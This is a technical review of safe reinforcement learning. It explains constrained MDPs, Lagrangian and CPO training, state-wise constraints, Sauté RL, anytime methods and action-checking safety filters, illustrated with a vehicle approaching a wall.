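# Limits of safe reinforcement learning: narrow applications, dependence on dynamics models and missing guarantees

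## What safe reinforcement learning promises, and three ways it falls short

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and observing how well they turn out. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the agent must respect along the way. For example, a robot arm must not strike the person working beside it, and a power converter must not exceed its rated current. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review covering both control theory and machine learning, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) found that the field had grown from tens of publications to over a thousand in a few years. Practical use has lagged behind. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that most applications of reinforcement learning were still simulations.

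Critics repeatedly raise three problems with safe reinforcement learning methods: some work for only one application, some need a model of how the system responds to actions, and some do not strictly guarantee that the safety limits will hold. Few methods have all three problems in equal measure, because methods usually avoid one by accepting another.

### Learning by trial and error

At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings (for a vehicle, perhaps its position and speed), picks an action such as braking, and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The rule by which it chooses an action in each state is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect. The standard formal description is a Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r$, and transition probabilities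 $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over runs under that policy and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The transition probabilities are the system's dynamics, and the agent does not normally know them. A dynamics model describes them by specifying which next states can follow from a given state and action. Model-free methods improve the policy from experience without a dynamics model, while model-based methods start with one or learn one, then use it to improve the policy.

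An agent that learns by trial and error has to explore. If it only repeats what has worked so far, it will miss better actions, so it also has to try actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict. At the start of training it knows so little that its actions are close to random. A bad action in a video game does no lasting harm, but on a physical machine it can break a gearbox or injure a bystander. The reward does not offer much protection either. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns a high reward by driving fast, which also raises its chance of a collision. The designer could subtract a penalty for each collision, but would have to decide how large to make it, and the agent would still learn about the penalty by colliding.

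### The vehicle and the wall

A small example makes the later arguments easier to follow. A vehicle rolls towards a wall. Its state is two numbers, the distance $d$ to the wall and the speed $v$, and its brakes can slow it by at most $b$ metres per second in each second. It must never hit the wall. At full braking it stops after $v/b$ seconds, having covered $v^2/2b$ metres, so it is safe only if

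$$v^2 \le 2bd.$$

At $v = 10$ m/s and $b = 5$ m/s², the vehicle needs 10 metres to stop. If it is 6 metres from an obstacle at that speed, it has not yet crashed, but no action can prevent a crash.

In general, a system that satisfies its constraints now may be unable to keep satisfying them. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) separates the safe set, which holds the states that satisfy every constraint now, from the feasible set, which holds the states from which a given policy will continue to satisfy them. Limited braking is one reason the two sets differ. The states with $v^2 \le 2bd$ form a control invariant set, meaning that from any state in the set, some available action keeps the vehicle inside it. Full braking does this because it reduces $v^2$ and $2bd$ at the same rate, so the inequality holds until the vehicle stops.

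Sensors can measure $d$ and $v$, but the braking deceleration $b$ is part of the dynamics and depends on the tyres, the load and the road. Somebody has to know it beforehand or find it out by braking.

### Three kinds of constraint

"Safe" has more than one meaning in this literature. Gu and colleagues list several, among them that the agent never reaches an unsafe state, that it can always return to the states it has visited, and that it acts as humans wish. Most technical work settles on numerical constraints, and the usual framework for them is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds to the ordinary decision process a cost function $c$ and a cost budget $\xi$, the highest expected total cost that a policy may incur:

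$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le \xi.$$

The cost might be 1 for any step in which the vehicle touches the wall and 0 otherwise. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) attributes the popularity of this form to the fact that expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward. The two can therefore be combined in one weighted sum, which is the basis of Lagrangian training.

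The weakness of this constraint is that it limits only an expected value. Suppose the budget is 5 unsafe steps per run, without discounting. A policy that spends 50 steps in unsafe states in one run out of ten, and none in the other nine, meets the budget exactly. So does a policy that spends 5 steps in unsafe states in every run. Neither policy would be acceptable if a single unsafe step meant a crash.

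A probabilistic constraint instead requires a limit to hold with at least a given probability $p$. Brunke and colleagues write the condition for each time step separately, while the joint version in the survey by Wachi and colleagues bounds the chance of entering an unsafe state at any point in a run. The difference matters because, if the steps were independent, a limit that holds with probability 0.999 at each step would hold throughout a run of 1,000 steps only about 37 per cent of the time.

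A hard constraint must hold in every state visited:

$$c(s_t, a_t) \le w \quad \text{for every step } t,$$

with $w$ the highest cost allowed in any single step. Zhao and colleagues argue that many real limits are of this type, and their example is a robot holding a glass. It may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. How careful the robot was earlier makes no difference, and neither does its average over many glasses.

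These kinds of constraint partly overlap. As Wachi and colleagues note, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state cannot exceed the expected number of visits to unsafe states. An undiscounted budget of 0.01 on such visits therefore caps the chance of an unsafe run at 1 per cent. Because costs are never negative, a budget of zero means that violations have probability zero, so a CMDP can in principle express something very close to a hard constraint. However, Gu and colleagues warn that a budget of zero can ruin the reward. Learning algorithms also only estimate the expected cost from samples, so they can exceed a small budget without any sign of it in the data. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning (2025)* points out that a policy which satisfies constraints state by state is also safe in the CMDP sense, but the converse need not hold.

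Specifying a constraint does not ensure that a policy will satisfy it. Guarantees here are proofs that rest on stated assumptions. A strict guarantee establishes that the agent never violates a hard constraint during training or use, and a probabilistic guarantee establishes that a constraint holds with at least a given probability. Many methods are designed to satisfy a constraint but have neither guarantee. According to *ProSh* (2025), a paper on safety checks for model-free learning, traditional Lagrangian methods can converge towards a safe policy but give no formal guarantee for the policy they return.

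### Safe while learning, or safe once finished

Methods also differ in when they are safe. Zhao and colleagues distinguish safety after convergence, where only the final policy must respect the constraint, from safety during training, where every intermediate policy must respect it too. With only the first kind, the vehicle could hit the wall repeatedly while it learns to brake.

Whether an algorithm is safe during training or only afterwards is a separate question from the kind of constraint it satisfies, though discussions often merge the two. In the table of algorithms compiled by Wachi and colleagues, DOPE handles only an expected-cost budget, yet it is proven safe both during training and afterwards. Sauté RL meets a much stricter condition, keeping the total cost of a run within its limit with probability 1, but its proof covers only the finished policy. Offline methods, which learn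 from a fixed log of past data, are safe during training because they don't interact with the system until training is finished.

When a policy is trained in a simulator, crashes during training hurt nobody. But the simulator is itself a dynamics model, so the finished policy can be trusted only as far as the simulator matches the real machine. Brunke and colleagues describe the transfer from simulation to real systems as a research area in its own right.

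### The three limitations

A method is narrow when its safety depends on a part that someone designed for one system and would have to redesign for the next. For example, the inequality $v^2 \le 2bd$ works for a vehicle facing a wall but not for a drone in wind. Learned constraints can also be narrow. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that constraints fitted too closely to the training environment may not transfer, and that the agent may then behave unsafely in new situations.

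A safe reinforcement learning method depends on a dynamics model if it cannot run, or loses its guarantee, without a description of how the system responds to actions. Zhao and colleagues tabulate the assumptions behind various guarantees. These range from completely known dynamics, through a simplified model of a steered vehicle and a simulator that the agent can query, to a Lipschitz condition, which only limits how much the outcome can change when the state or action changes slightly. Even a method called "model-free" is worth checking for such assumptions, since the name may describe only how it improves the policy, and the component that checks its actions may still use a model.

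The guarantee is missing when nobody has proved that the hard constraint holds in every state the agent visits. Good test results can't replace that proof, because a policy that crashes in 0.3 per cent of runs still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing a thousand test runs without a crash.

These faults affect different methods. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the field roughly in two. Methods from machine learning cannot impose safety at every step, because any guarantees they have are probabilistic and apply only at convergence. Methods from control engineering can protect exploration, but they rely on accurate dynamics models or hand-crafted functions, which makes them hard to apply to a new system. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) largely agree in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. They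 write that CMDP methods are safe only in expectation, that safety during training typically rests on strong assumptions such as known dynamics or an existing safe controller, and that filters with hard guarantees often require substantial knowledge of the domain. The division describes most of the methods in use, although some, such as DOPE, do not fit it.

### Why the limitations are linked

Brunke and colleagues drew a map of the field that shows the connection. One axis is the level of safety a method achieves. At Level I the method merely encourages the agent to respect the constraint, through a penalty or an expected-cost budget; at Level II the constraint holds with a given probability; at Level III it always holds. The other axis is how far the method relies on data as opposed to prior knowledge of the dynamics. The review sorts the literature into three families, which land in different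 places:

| Family of methods | Knowledge of the dynamics at the start | Safety level |
|---|---|---|
| Control methods that learn the uncertain part of a model | A prior model, often of known structure | II or III |
| Reinforcement learning that encourages safety | Usually none | I |
| Certification of a learned policy, for example by a safety filter that checks each action | A prior model and some limit on its error | Typically II or III |

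This pattern arises because, before the vehicle has ever braked, its data are compatible with both strong brakes and no brakes at all. Any guarantee that it will stop must therefore come from something other than the data, such as a lower limit on $b$ that someone has supplied. Brunke and colleagues make the general point that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. Later theoretical work shows precisely what no learner can achieve without such assumptions.

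The review cites work on control barrier functions that reaches Level II without a prior model of the system, although it still makes assumptions about the dynamics. These functions define a safe set and limit how fast the system may approach its edge. Wallscheid's *Lecture 14*, from a course at Paderborn University, redraws the map with finer steps between unknown and known dynamics, including dynamics that are mainly linear and dynamics that are nonlinear but have a known structure. One region of his map is labelled "unresolved".

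Oddly, neither version has an axis for narrowness, even though it often accompanies the other two shortcomings. Wallscheid's chart does include the label "application specific safety shields", and his example shows why a shield can be so specific. The system is an inverter, a device that supplies alternating current to a small electrical grid, and the shield must reject any action that would later lead to excessive current or voltage. Identifying those actions requires a model of that inverter. The shield can estimate the model from training data, so the engineer needn't supply the values by hand, but the model still describes only the inverter that produced the data.

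## Training against a cost budget

The most general safe reinforcement learning methods require the user to supply only a cost signal that marks unsafe steps and a budget for the expected total cost. They need no dynamics model, and the same program can train a four-legged or a wheeled robot without any part built specially for either. They therefore largely avoid two of the three limitations, but for several separate reasons they provide no strict guarantee.

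### The Lagrangian method

A fixed penalty for unsafe steps is hard to set. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and assigned a cost whenever it left a narrow safe strip. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot pursued reward and incurred very high costs. With a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

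Lagrangian methods adjust the coefficient during training. They combine reward and cost in one expression,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - \xi\bigr),$$

where $\xi$ is the cost budget and $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, is the current price of a unit of cost. Training then repeats three steps:

1. **Policy update.** With $\lambda$ held fixed, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy to raise expected reward minus $\lambda$ times expected cost.
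2. **Cost estimate.** The agent runs the policy and averages the cost over the runs, which gives an estimate $\hat J_c$ of the expected cost.
3. **Multiplier update.** The algorithm raises $\lambda$ if the estimate exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise, never going below zero: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(\hat J_c - \xi)\bigr)$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how fast the price moves.

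In a simplified version of the vehicle and wall example, the budget is 0.01 collisions per run and the vehicle has only two policies. Driving fast earns 5 more units of reward per run than driving carefully, but it causes a collision in 30 per cent of runs, while careful driving causes none. Careful driving becomes the better choice only when $0.3\lambda > 5$, so the multiplier $\lambda$ has to rise to about 16.7. If $\lambda$ starts at zero, $\alpha$ is 1 and each round consists of 1,000 runs, every round of fast driving adds $0.3 - 0.01 = 0.29$ to $\lambda$. The vehicle therefore drives fast for 58 rounds and has about 17,400 collisions before it slows down.

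A larger learning rate shortens this phase but makes the vehicle alternate between careful and fast driving. With $\alpha = 100$, one fast round raises $\lambda$ to 29, and the vehicle switches to careful driving at once. Each careful round stays under budget and so lowers $\lambda$ by 1. After 13 careful rounds, $\lambda$ is too low and the vehicle speeds up again. In the long run, one round in thirty is fast. The average collision rate then equals the budget, although each fast round contains about 300 collisions.

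Real policies change more gradually, but the same two problems appear in experiments. Achiam and colleagues compared their method with a Lagrangian baseline that used the multiplier update above. On the circle task, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within budget until about the 350th update. It then learned to run, and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within budget but could substantially reduce its reward.

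*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains the oscillation using control engineering. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which makes it a pure integral controller, so it reacts late and then overshoots. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) had already damped the oscillation by adding two terms to the multiplier, one proportional to the present violation and one to its rate of change. Zhang and colleagues object that the result depends heavily on how the user sets the gains on the three terms. Their version estimates the disturbance acting on the cost and cancels it.

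At the start of training, the expected cost is usually far above the budget, and forcing it down immediately makes the multiplier jump. Zhang and colleagues therefore set a temporary target that starts at the current cost and declines smoothly to the budget. This deliberately lets the agent exceed the real limit for a while, because a gradual approach makes training more stable. Their theory gives a minimum setting for the disturbance estimator, but that minimum depends on bounds on how quickly the cost can shift during training. The theory concerns the multiplier's stability and does not rule out unsafe states.

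### Constrained Policy Optimization and its bound

Achiam and colleagues wanted limits that hold at every update, not only once the multiplier has settled. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), calculates a new multiplier from scratch each time. It uses the cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$, which measures how much extra cost follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then returns to its current policy $\pi_k$. From runs of $\pi_k$, CPO looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest estimated reward that satisfies two conditions:

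$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\; a \sim \pi}\bigl[A_c(s,a)\bigr] \le \xi \quad\text{and}\quad \bar D(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The left-hand condition predicts the new policy's cost. The right-hand condition limits the step size $\delta$, measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ.

The prediction contains an error that no amount of data from $\pi_k$ removes. It takes the actions from the new policy but the states from the old one. Once the new policy runs, it will reach other states, and the cost there may be higher. Achiam and colleagues bound this error by showing that two policies which choose similar actions on average must also visit similar states. For the policy $\pi_{k+1}$ that solves the problem above, they prove

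$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le \xi + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\epsilon_c,$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a step size of 0.01, the fraction is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02} \times 0.99}{0.01^2} \approx 1{,}400.$$

The expected cost may therefore exceed the budget by 1,400 times $\epsilon_c$. Suppose a collision costs 1 and ends the run. If the old policy brakes at the last point where the vehicle can still stop, and the new one waits, $\epsilon_c$ can come close to 1. The bound then permits about 1,400 expected collisions in a run that can contain only one. Even if unsafe steps can recur, at a cost of 1 each, the discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so the bound does not exclude any possible total unless $\epsilon_c$ is below about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues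 used a discount factor of 0.995 with the same step size in their experiments, which raises the multiple to about 5,600.

Smaller steps would tighten the bound, but the permitted excess falls only with the square root of $\delta$. With $\epsilon_c = 1$, reducing the excess from 1,400 to 1 would require a $\delta$ about two million times smaller. Achiam and colleagues derived an exact update that keeps every policy within budget by adding the worst-case error to the predicted cost, but they judged its steps too small for practical use and built CPO as an approximation.

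Summaries of the literature often don't distinguish CPO's exact update from the algorithm people run. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), for example, credits CPO with ensuring that each policy update is safe, which describes the exact update. For the algorithm people run, the guarantee in the original abstract is only for "near-constraint satisfaction".

Violations can be rare even when the bound is loose. In the tests by Achiam and colleagues, CPO kept the cost close to its limit, and almost exactly at the limit on the simplest tasks, but the bound is too loose to guarantee this.

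### Four reasons why strict safety is missing

The budget limits only the average cost per run, so collisions can still add up over training, even with perfect estimates and a perfect optimiser. If the vehicle exactly meets a budget of 0.01 collisions per run, the expected total over 10,000 runs is 100 collisions, and training easily takes that many runs. The four-legged robot on the circle task completed about 200 runs per update, and some 70,000 in total by the time it learned to run.

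A method of this kind also has to exceed the limit to learn to stay within it. If the multiplier starts at zero, the agent is unconstrained until the measured cost exceeds the budget and the multiplier begins to rise. CPO reacts sooner, but it also estimates the cost of unsafe actions from runs that contain some. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025), the CMDP framework deliberately permits violations during training, which makes the budget hard to set when the user wants almost none. The budget has to be large enough for the agent to explore but small enough to make the finished policy safe.

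The cost estimate is least reliable when violations are rare. If the true collision rate is 1 per cent, a batch of 200 runs contains no collisions about 13 per cent of the time, and the multiplier then falls when it should stay where it is. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) shows that the relative variance of such an estimate grows in proportion to $1/(pN)$, where $p$ is the violation probability and $N$ is the number of runs. Reducing the relative error to 10 per cent therefore takes about 10,000 runs if the probability is 0.01 and about 100 million if it is one in a million. The neural network that predicts future cost is also wrong early in training, because it has seen little data and the policy keeps changing. Achiam and colleagues found that one setting of their cost estimator substantially exaggerated the cost gradient on the more complex robots,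 and that CPO took unsafe steps as a result.

Finally, the algorithm used in practice only approximates the one in the theorem. CPO replaces the cost constraint with a linear approximation and checks the proposed policy against estimates from the same batch of runs. When it finds no policy that meets the constraint within the permitted step, it takes a recovery step that only reduces the cost, and the bound does not cover that step. Tangri and Calliess add that the bound does not account for estimation error. For Lagrangian methods, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*, point out that one well-known convergence proof for continuous problems requires the algorithm to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem between multiplier updates. Practical versions make a few policy updates instead.

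### Measured violations

Some of the clearest recent measurements come from Tangri and Calliess, who trained each method 30 times on each of three simulated tasks. They allowed each run at most a 2 per cent probability of exceeding its limit on total cost. In EcoAnt a four-legged robot has a limited battery, in PointGoal a robot steers around hazardous areas, and in IcyLake an agent crosses a small grid with icy tiles. They gave CPO a cost of 1 for any run that exceeded the limit, so that the expected cost equalled the violation probability. The table gives the average violation probability over the second half of training and, in brackets, the share of the 30 trainings in which that average stayed within 2 per cent.

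| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard method without constraints | 69.4% (0%) | 51.2% (0%) | 30.8% (0%) |
| CPO | 3.0% (0%) | 6.0% (0%) | 4.1% (7%) |
| CPPO, a Lagrangian method that limits the average of the worst runs | 4.8% (3%) | 4.5% (47%) | 35.4% (0%) |
| CVaR-CPO, a CPO variant with the same kind of limit | 3.8% (0%) | 1.5% (87%) | 2.0% (53%) |
| Canary, the method Tangri and Calliess propose | 0.2% (100%) | 1.1% (87%) | 1.6% (87%) |

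CPO had far fewer violations than PPO but still settled above the permitted level on every task. The comparison is hard for CPO because it is difficult to learn from a signal that appears only in the few runs that exceed the limit. However, the task is realistic, since safety usually requires making a rare event rarer.

Canary avoids the sparse signal by using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a run's total cost. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, limits the chance that the cost lands well above the mean. To guarantee at most a 2 per cent chance of exceeding the cost limit, the mean must be at least $7\sigma$ below it. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, all 60 trainings missed this condition, but most still met the 2 per cent target because real cost distributions are seldom as bad as the worst case. The caution also lowered the reward, and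 on EcoAnt Canary earned 81, compared with 203 for CPO and 1,321 for PPO.

Canary does not close the theoretical gap either. Its guarantee contains the same factor $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ as CPO's, with a discount factor for cost in place of $\gamma$. Tangri and Calliess ran their experiments without discounting cost, which makes the factor infinite.

Zhang and colleagues report that their controller made violations up to 74 per cent less frequent and up to 89 per cent smaller on OmniSafe benchmarks, so about a quarter of the violations remained even in the best case. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) addresses the same oscillation in policies that generate actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Its method adds a term that penalises violations more steeply as they grow. The term steadied the multiplier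 and brought the policy to its safety threshold sooner, but training took about 2.7 times as long as with a common Lagrangian baseline.

Most earlier evidence comes from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019. Its developers no longer maintain it, and researchers now mainly use its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, which includes all the old tasks. *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021) compared CPO and two Lagrangian methods on a Safety Gym task in which a robot had to reach a goal without entering hazards. All three took unsafe actions as they learned. The paper's own method took none, but it divided the map into a 50 × 50 grid and planned over it, so it was not a general method that learns from experience alone.

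The ranking of the general methods varies with the task. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark covering several types of robot, found Lagrangian methods the safest overall and noted a similar pattern in the 2019 experiments. CPO and related methods earned nearly as much reward as unconstrained learning, but became less safe as the robots grew more complex. On robot arms, Lagrangian methods had trouble earning any reward. These results don't suggest that choosing a better standard algorithm would eliminate violations.

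### Constraints on every state

One response is to stop averaging over whole runs. A constraint on the immediate cost of each step would come too late, because a crash can be unavoidable before it has cost anything. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, therefore limit the expected discounted cost from each state onwards:

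$$Q_c(s_t, a_t) \le 0.1 \quad \text{for every state the agent visits.}$$

The cost is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. If the state and action alone determine the cost, a single unsafe step breaks this limit. A policy that met the limit in every visited state would therefore never take an unsafe step, which in theory solves the averaging problem.

The agent still has to learn $Q_c$ from violations. The 2022 evaluation aims for a safe final policy and leaves zero violations during training to methods with a known dynamics model or a carefully designed energy function. It also notes that training with a "soft" loss, which only penalizes violations, seldom produces a policy with zero cost even at the end. Its remedy corrects each proposed action in up to 20 small steps that reduce the predicted cost, but this correction relies on the learned prediction and doesn't always converge.

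Another approach gives every state its own multiplier, usually the output of a second neural network. The penalty for unsafe behaviour can then be high near a wall and low on an open road. But if a crash is already unavoidable from a state, no policy satisfies the constraint there, so that state's multiplier grows without limit and can destabilise training. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stabilises the multiplier network by training it with supervised regression, and proves that this procedure converges to an optimal policy. Like most guarantees for Lagrangian methods, this one applies only at the end of training.

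### Carrying the budget in the state

Sauté RL, which the first section mentioned for its guarantee on the total cost of a run, changes the description of the problem rather than the training algorithm. It adds the unspent budget $z_t$ to the state. Without discounting, $z_0 = \xi$ and

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - c(s_t, a_t).$$

The agent receives its ordinary reward while its remaining budget $z_t$ is at or above zero, and a large penalty instead when $z_t$ is below zero. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can solve this new problem, and the agent can act more cautiously as its budget runs down. An ordinary CMDP policy has no record of the cost it has already incurred, so it cannot compensate for high costs early on.

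*Saute RL* (2022) compares costs during training on Car Goal, a Safety Gym task. An unconstrained agent had a mean cost of 19.9 per run. CPO reduced it only to 16.8, a Lagrangian method to 16.7 and Stooke and colleagues' controller to 13.7. Sauté RL averaged 0.22, with almost no loss of reward, and at least 99 per cent of its runs had no cost. The remaining runs, at most 1 in 100, must therefore have had a mean cost of at least 22, which is higher than the unconstrained agent's mean.

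The guarantee assumes that some policy can stay within the budget and that the learning algorithm finds an optimal one under an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget. A program has to use a finite penalty and an imperfect optimiser. The extra variable helps most when harm accumulates gradually, as with battery use or wear. It gives no warning of a single fatal collision, because the vehicle's budget stays full until impact.

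### Keeping every policy within budget

"Anytime" methods address the training phase. Mestres and colleagues define an anytime algorithm as one whose policy satisfies the constraints at every iteration, so that a user could stop training at any point and still have an acceptable policy. Their method chooses each change $u$ to the policy's parameters $\theta$ to be as close as possible to the direction that most improves reward, subject to

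$$a\,g(\theta) + \nabla g(\theta)^\top u + \frac{b}{2}\lVert u \rVert^2 \le 0, \qquad g(\theta) = J_c(\pi_\theta) - \xi,$$

with $a$ and $b$ positive. Well below the budget $g$ is strongly negative, and the cost may rise a little. As the policy approaches the limit, the permitted rise shrinks to nothing, and above the limit the cost has to fall. The last term reserves a margin for the curvature that a straight-line approximation leaves out. CPO has no comparable term.

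Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that any such guarantee can hold only with some probability, because $g$ and its gradient have to be estimated from sampled runs. They calculate how many runs are enough for a safe policy to remain safe after an update, at whatever confidence the user chooses. That confidence applies to one update at a time. One simple way to be 95 per cent sure of all 500 updates in a training run is to require 99.99 per cent for each, which takes more runs. The proof also assumes that reward and cost vary smoothly with the policy's parameters and that the constraints meet certain regularity conditions. The method does not need a dynamics model, and it can reuse runs from earlier policies. The tests so far cover a navigation example and the cart-pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

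The policies used during training can all be safe only if the first one is. Mestres and colleagues' method can also recover from a starting policy that is slightly over budget, but then the early policies are over budget too. They note that IPO, another method of this type, assumes a safe initial policy, and Latyshev and colleagues make a similar complaint about other algorithms with formal guarantees. The vehicle can easily meet this requirement because standing still is safe, but a drone already in the air has no such simple starting policy.

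"Safe" in these proofs still means that the policy's expected cost is within the budget. Discounting weakens the link between that cost and the chance of an unsafe run. Mestres and colleagues cite a result that if the discounted expected number of unsafe steps is at most $\gamma^T q$, the agent stays safe for $T$ steps with a probability of at least $1 - q$, because each of those steps has a weight of at least $\gamma^T$. For $q = 0.01$ and a discount factor of 0.99, this guarantee requires a budget of about 0.0037 for 100 steps and 0.0000004 for 1,000. Leaving cost undiscounted avoids this shrinkage but makes the CPO bound infinite.

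## Checking every action before it is executed

A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes against a dynamics model before the machine executes it, and allows only actions it can verify as safe. Cost-budget methods, by contrast, learn from violations. The safety proof applies to the filter's check, not to the policy, so it holds from the first random action of training. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that give hard guarantees during both training and use.

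### Why a safe action always remains

The core of a filter is its safety function, which takes a state and an action and returns a verdict:

$$\varphi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the filter can verify } a \text{ as safe in } s,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Let $A_\varphi(s)$ be the set of actions that the function accepts in state $s$. The function may accept an action only if every state $s'$ that could follow satisfies the constraint and has at least one accepted action ($A_\varphi(s') \neq \emptyset$). These states include any that could result from disturbances such as a gust of wind.

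The guarantee follows by induction. If the system starts in a safe state with at least one accepted action, and the filter executes an accepted action, then the next state is also safe and has an accepted action. The same argument applies at every later step, so the system never breaks the constraint and the filter always has an accepted action to execute. This holds however the policy chooses its proposals, so an untrained network is as safe behind the filter as a trained one.

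If the filter did not require the next state to have an accepted action, it could let the vehicle end up 6 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, as in the earlier example.

The definition is circular, because whether an action is acceptable depends on whether later actions are acceptable. Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to make it computable. If the engineer already has a control invariant set, the filter only needs to check that every possible next state lies inside it. Otherwise, the filter can predict several steps ahead and look for a sequence of actions that ends in such a set or keeps the system safe until the run is over.

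A safety function may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one. Too many false rejections make the system useless, as in Krasowski and colleagues' example of a car that stands at the side of the road forever. The safety proof also assumes that the model includes every way the real system can respond and that the sensors measure the state within known error limits.

### Three ways to correct an action

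Suppose the vehicle is 16 metres from the wall and moving at 10 m/s. It can brake at up to 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and it chooses a new acceleration $a$ every half second. After one step its speed and distance are

$$v' = 10 + 0.5a, \qquad d' = 11 - 0.125a.$$

The filter accepts $a$ if the new state lies in the control invariant set, which means $v'^2 \le 2bd' = 10d'$. The vehicle only moves towards the wall, so a check at the end of the step also covers the moments in between.

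| Action | Speed after 0.5 s | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking (−5 m/s²) | 7.5 m/s | 11.6 m | 5.6 m | accepted |
| Coasting (0 m/s²) | 10 m/s | 11 m | 10 m | accepted |
| Slight acceleration (0.87 m/s²) | 10.4 m/s | 10.9 m | 10.9 m | accepted, at the limit |
| Full acceleration (2 m/s²) | 11 m/s | 10.75 m | 12.1 m | rejected |

Substituting $v'$ and $d'$ into the condition gives $a^2 + 45a - 40 \le 0$, which yields the limit of 0.87. After full acceleration, the vehicle would still be more than 10 metres from the wall but could not stop in time.

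If the policy proposes full acceleration, the filter has to do something else. Krasowski and colleagues sort the existing methods by what that is.

**Replacement** executes a substitute, written $\psi(s)$, whenever the check fails:

$$a^{\varphi} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a)=1,\\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The substitute action can come from a backup policy, which for the vehicle means full braking. It can also be drawn at random from the accepted actions, which here range from −5 to 0.87 m/s². A backup policy is the only practical choice when the filter cannot compute the whole accepted set in time.

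**Projection** executes the accepted action closest to the proposal:

$$a^{\varphi} = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \mathrm{dist}(a, \hat a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s,\hat a) = 1.$$

For the vehicle this gives 0.87 m/s².

**Masking** removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, so the policy can pick anything from full braking up to 0.87 m/s². With a finite list of actions, the filter sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and rescales the others:

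$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \in A_\varphi(s)} \pi(a' \mid s)}.$$

If the policy gave full braking, coasting and full acceleration probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the masked probabilities are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.

Masking is harder when actions vary continuously. Krasowski and colleagues found no existing method for masking continuous actions and proposed linearly rescaling the full range of actions to fit the accepted range. In the example, a proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² becomes 0.87 m/s², and a proposal to coast becomes gentle braking at 0.81 m/s², although coasting was already safe. Their version also requires the two ranges to have the same centre. For the vehicle, this would shrink the accepted range to between −3.87 and 0.87 m/s², excluding the hardest braking.

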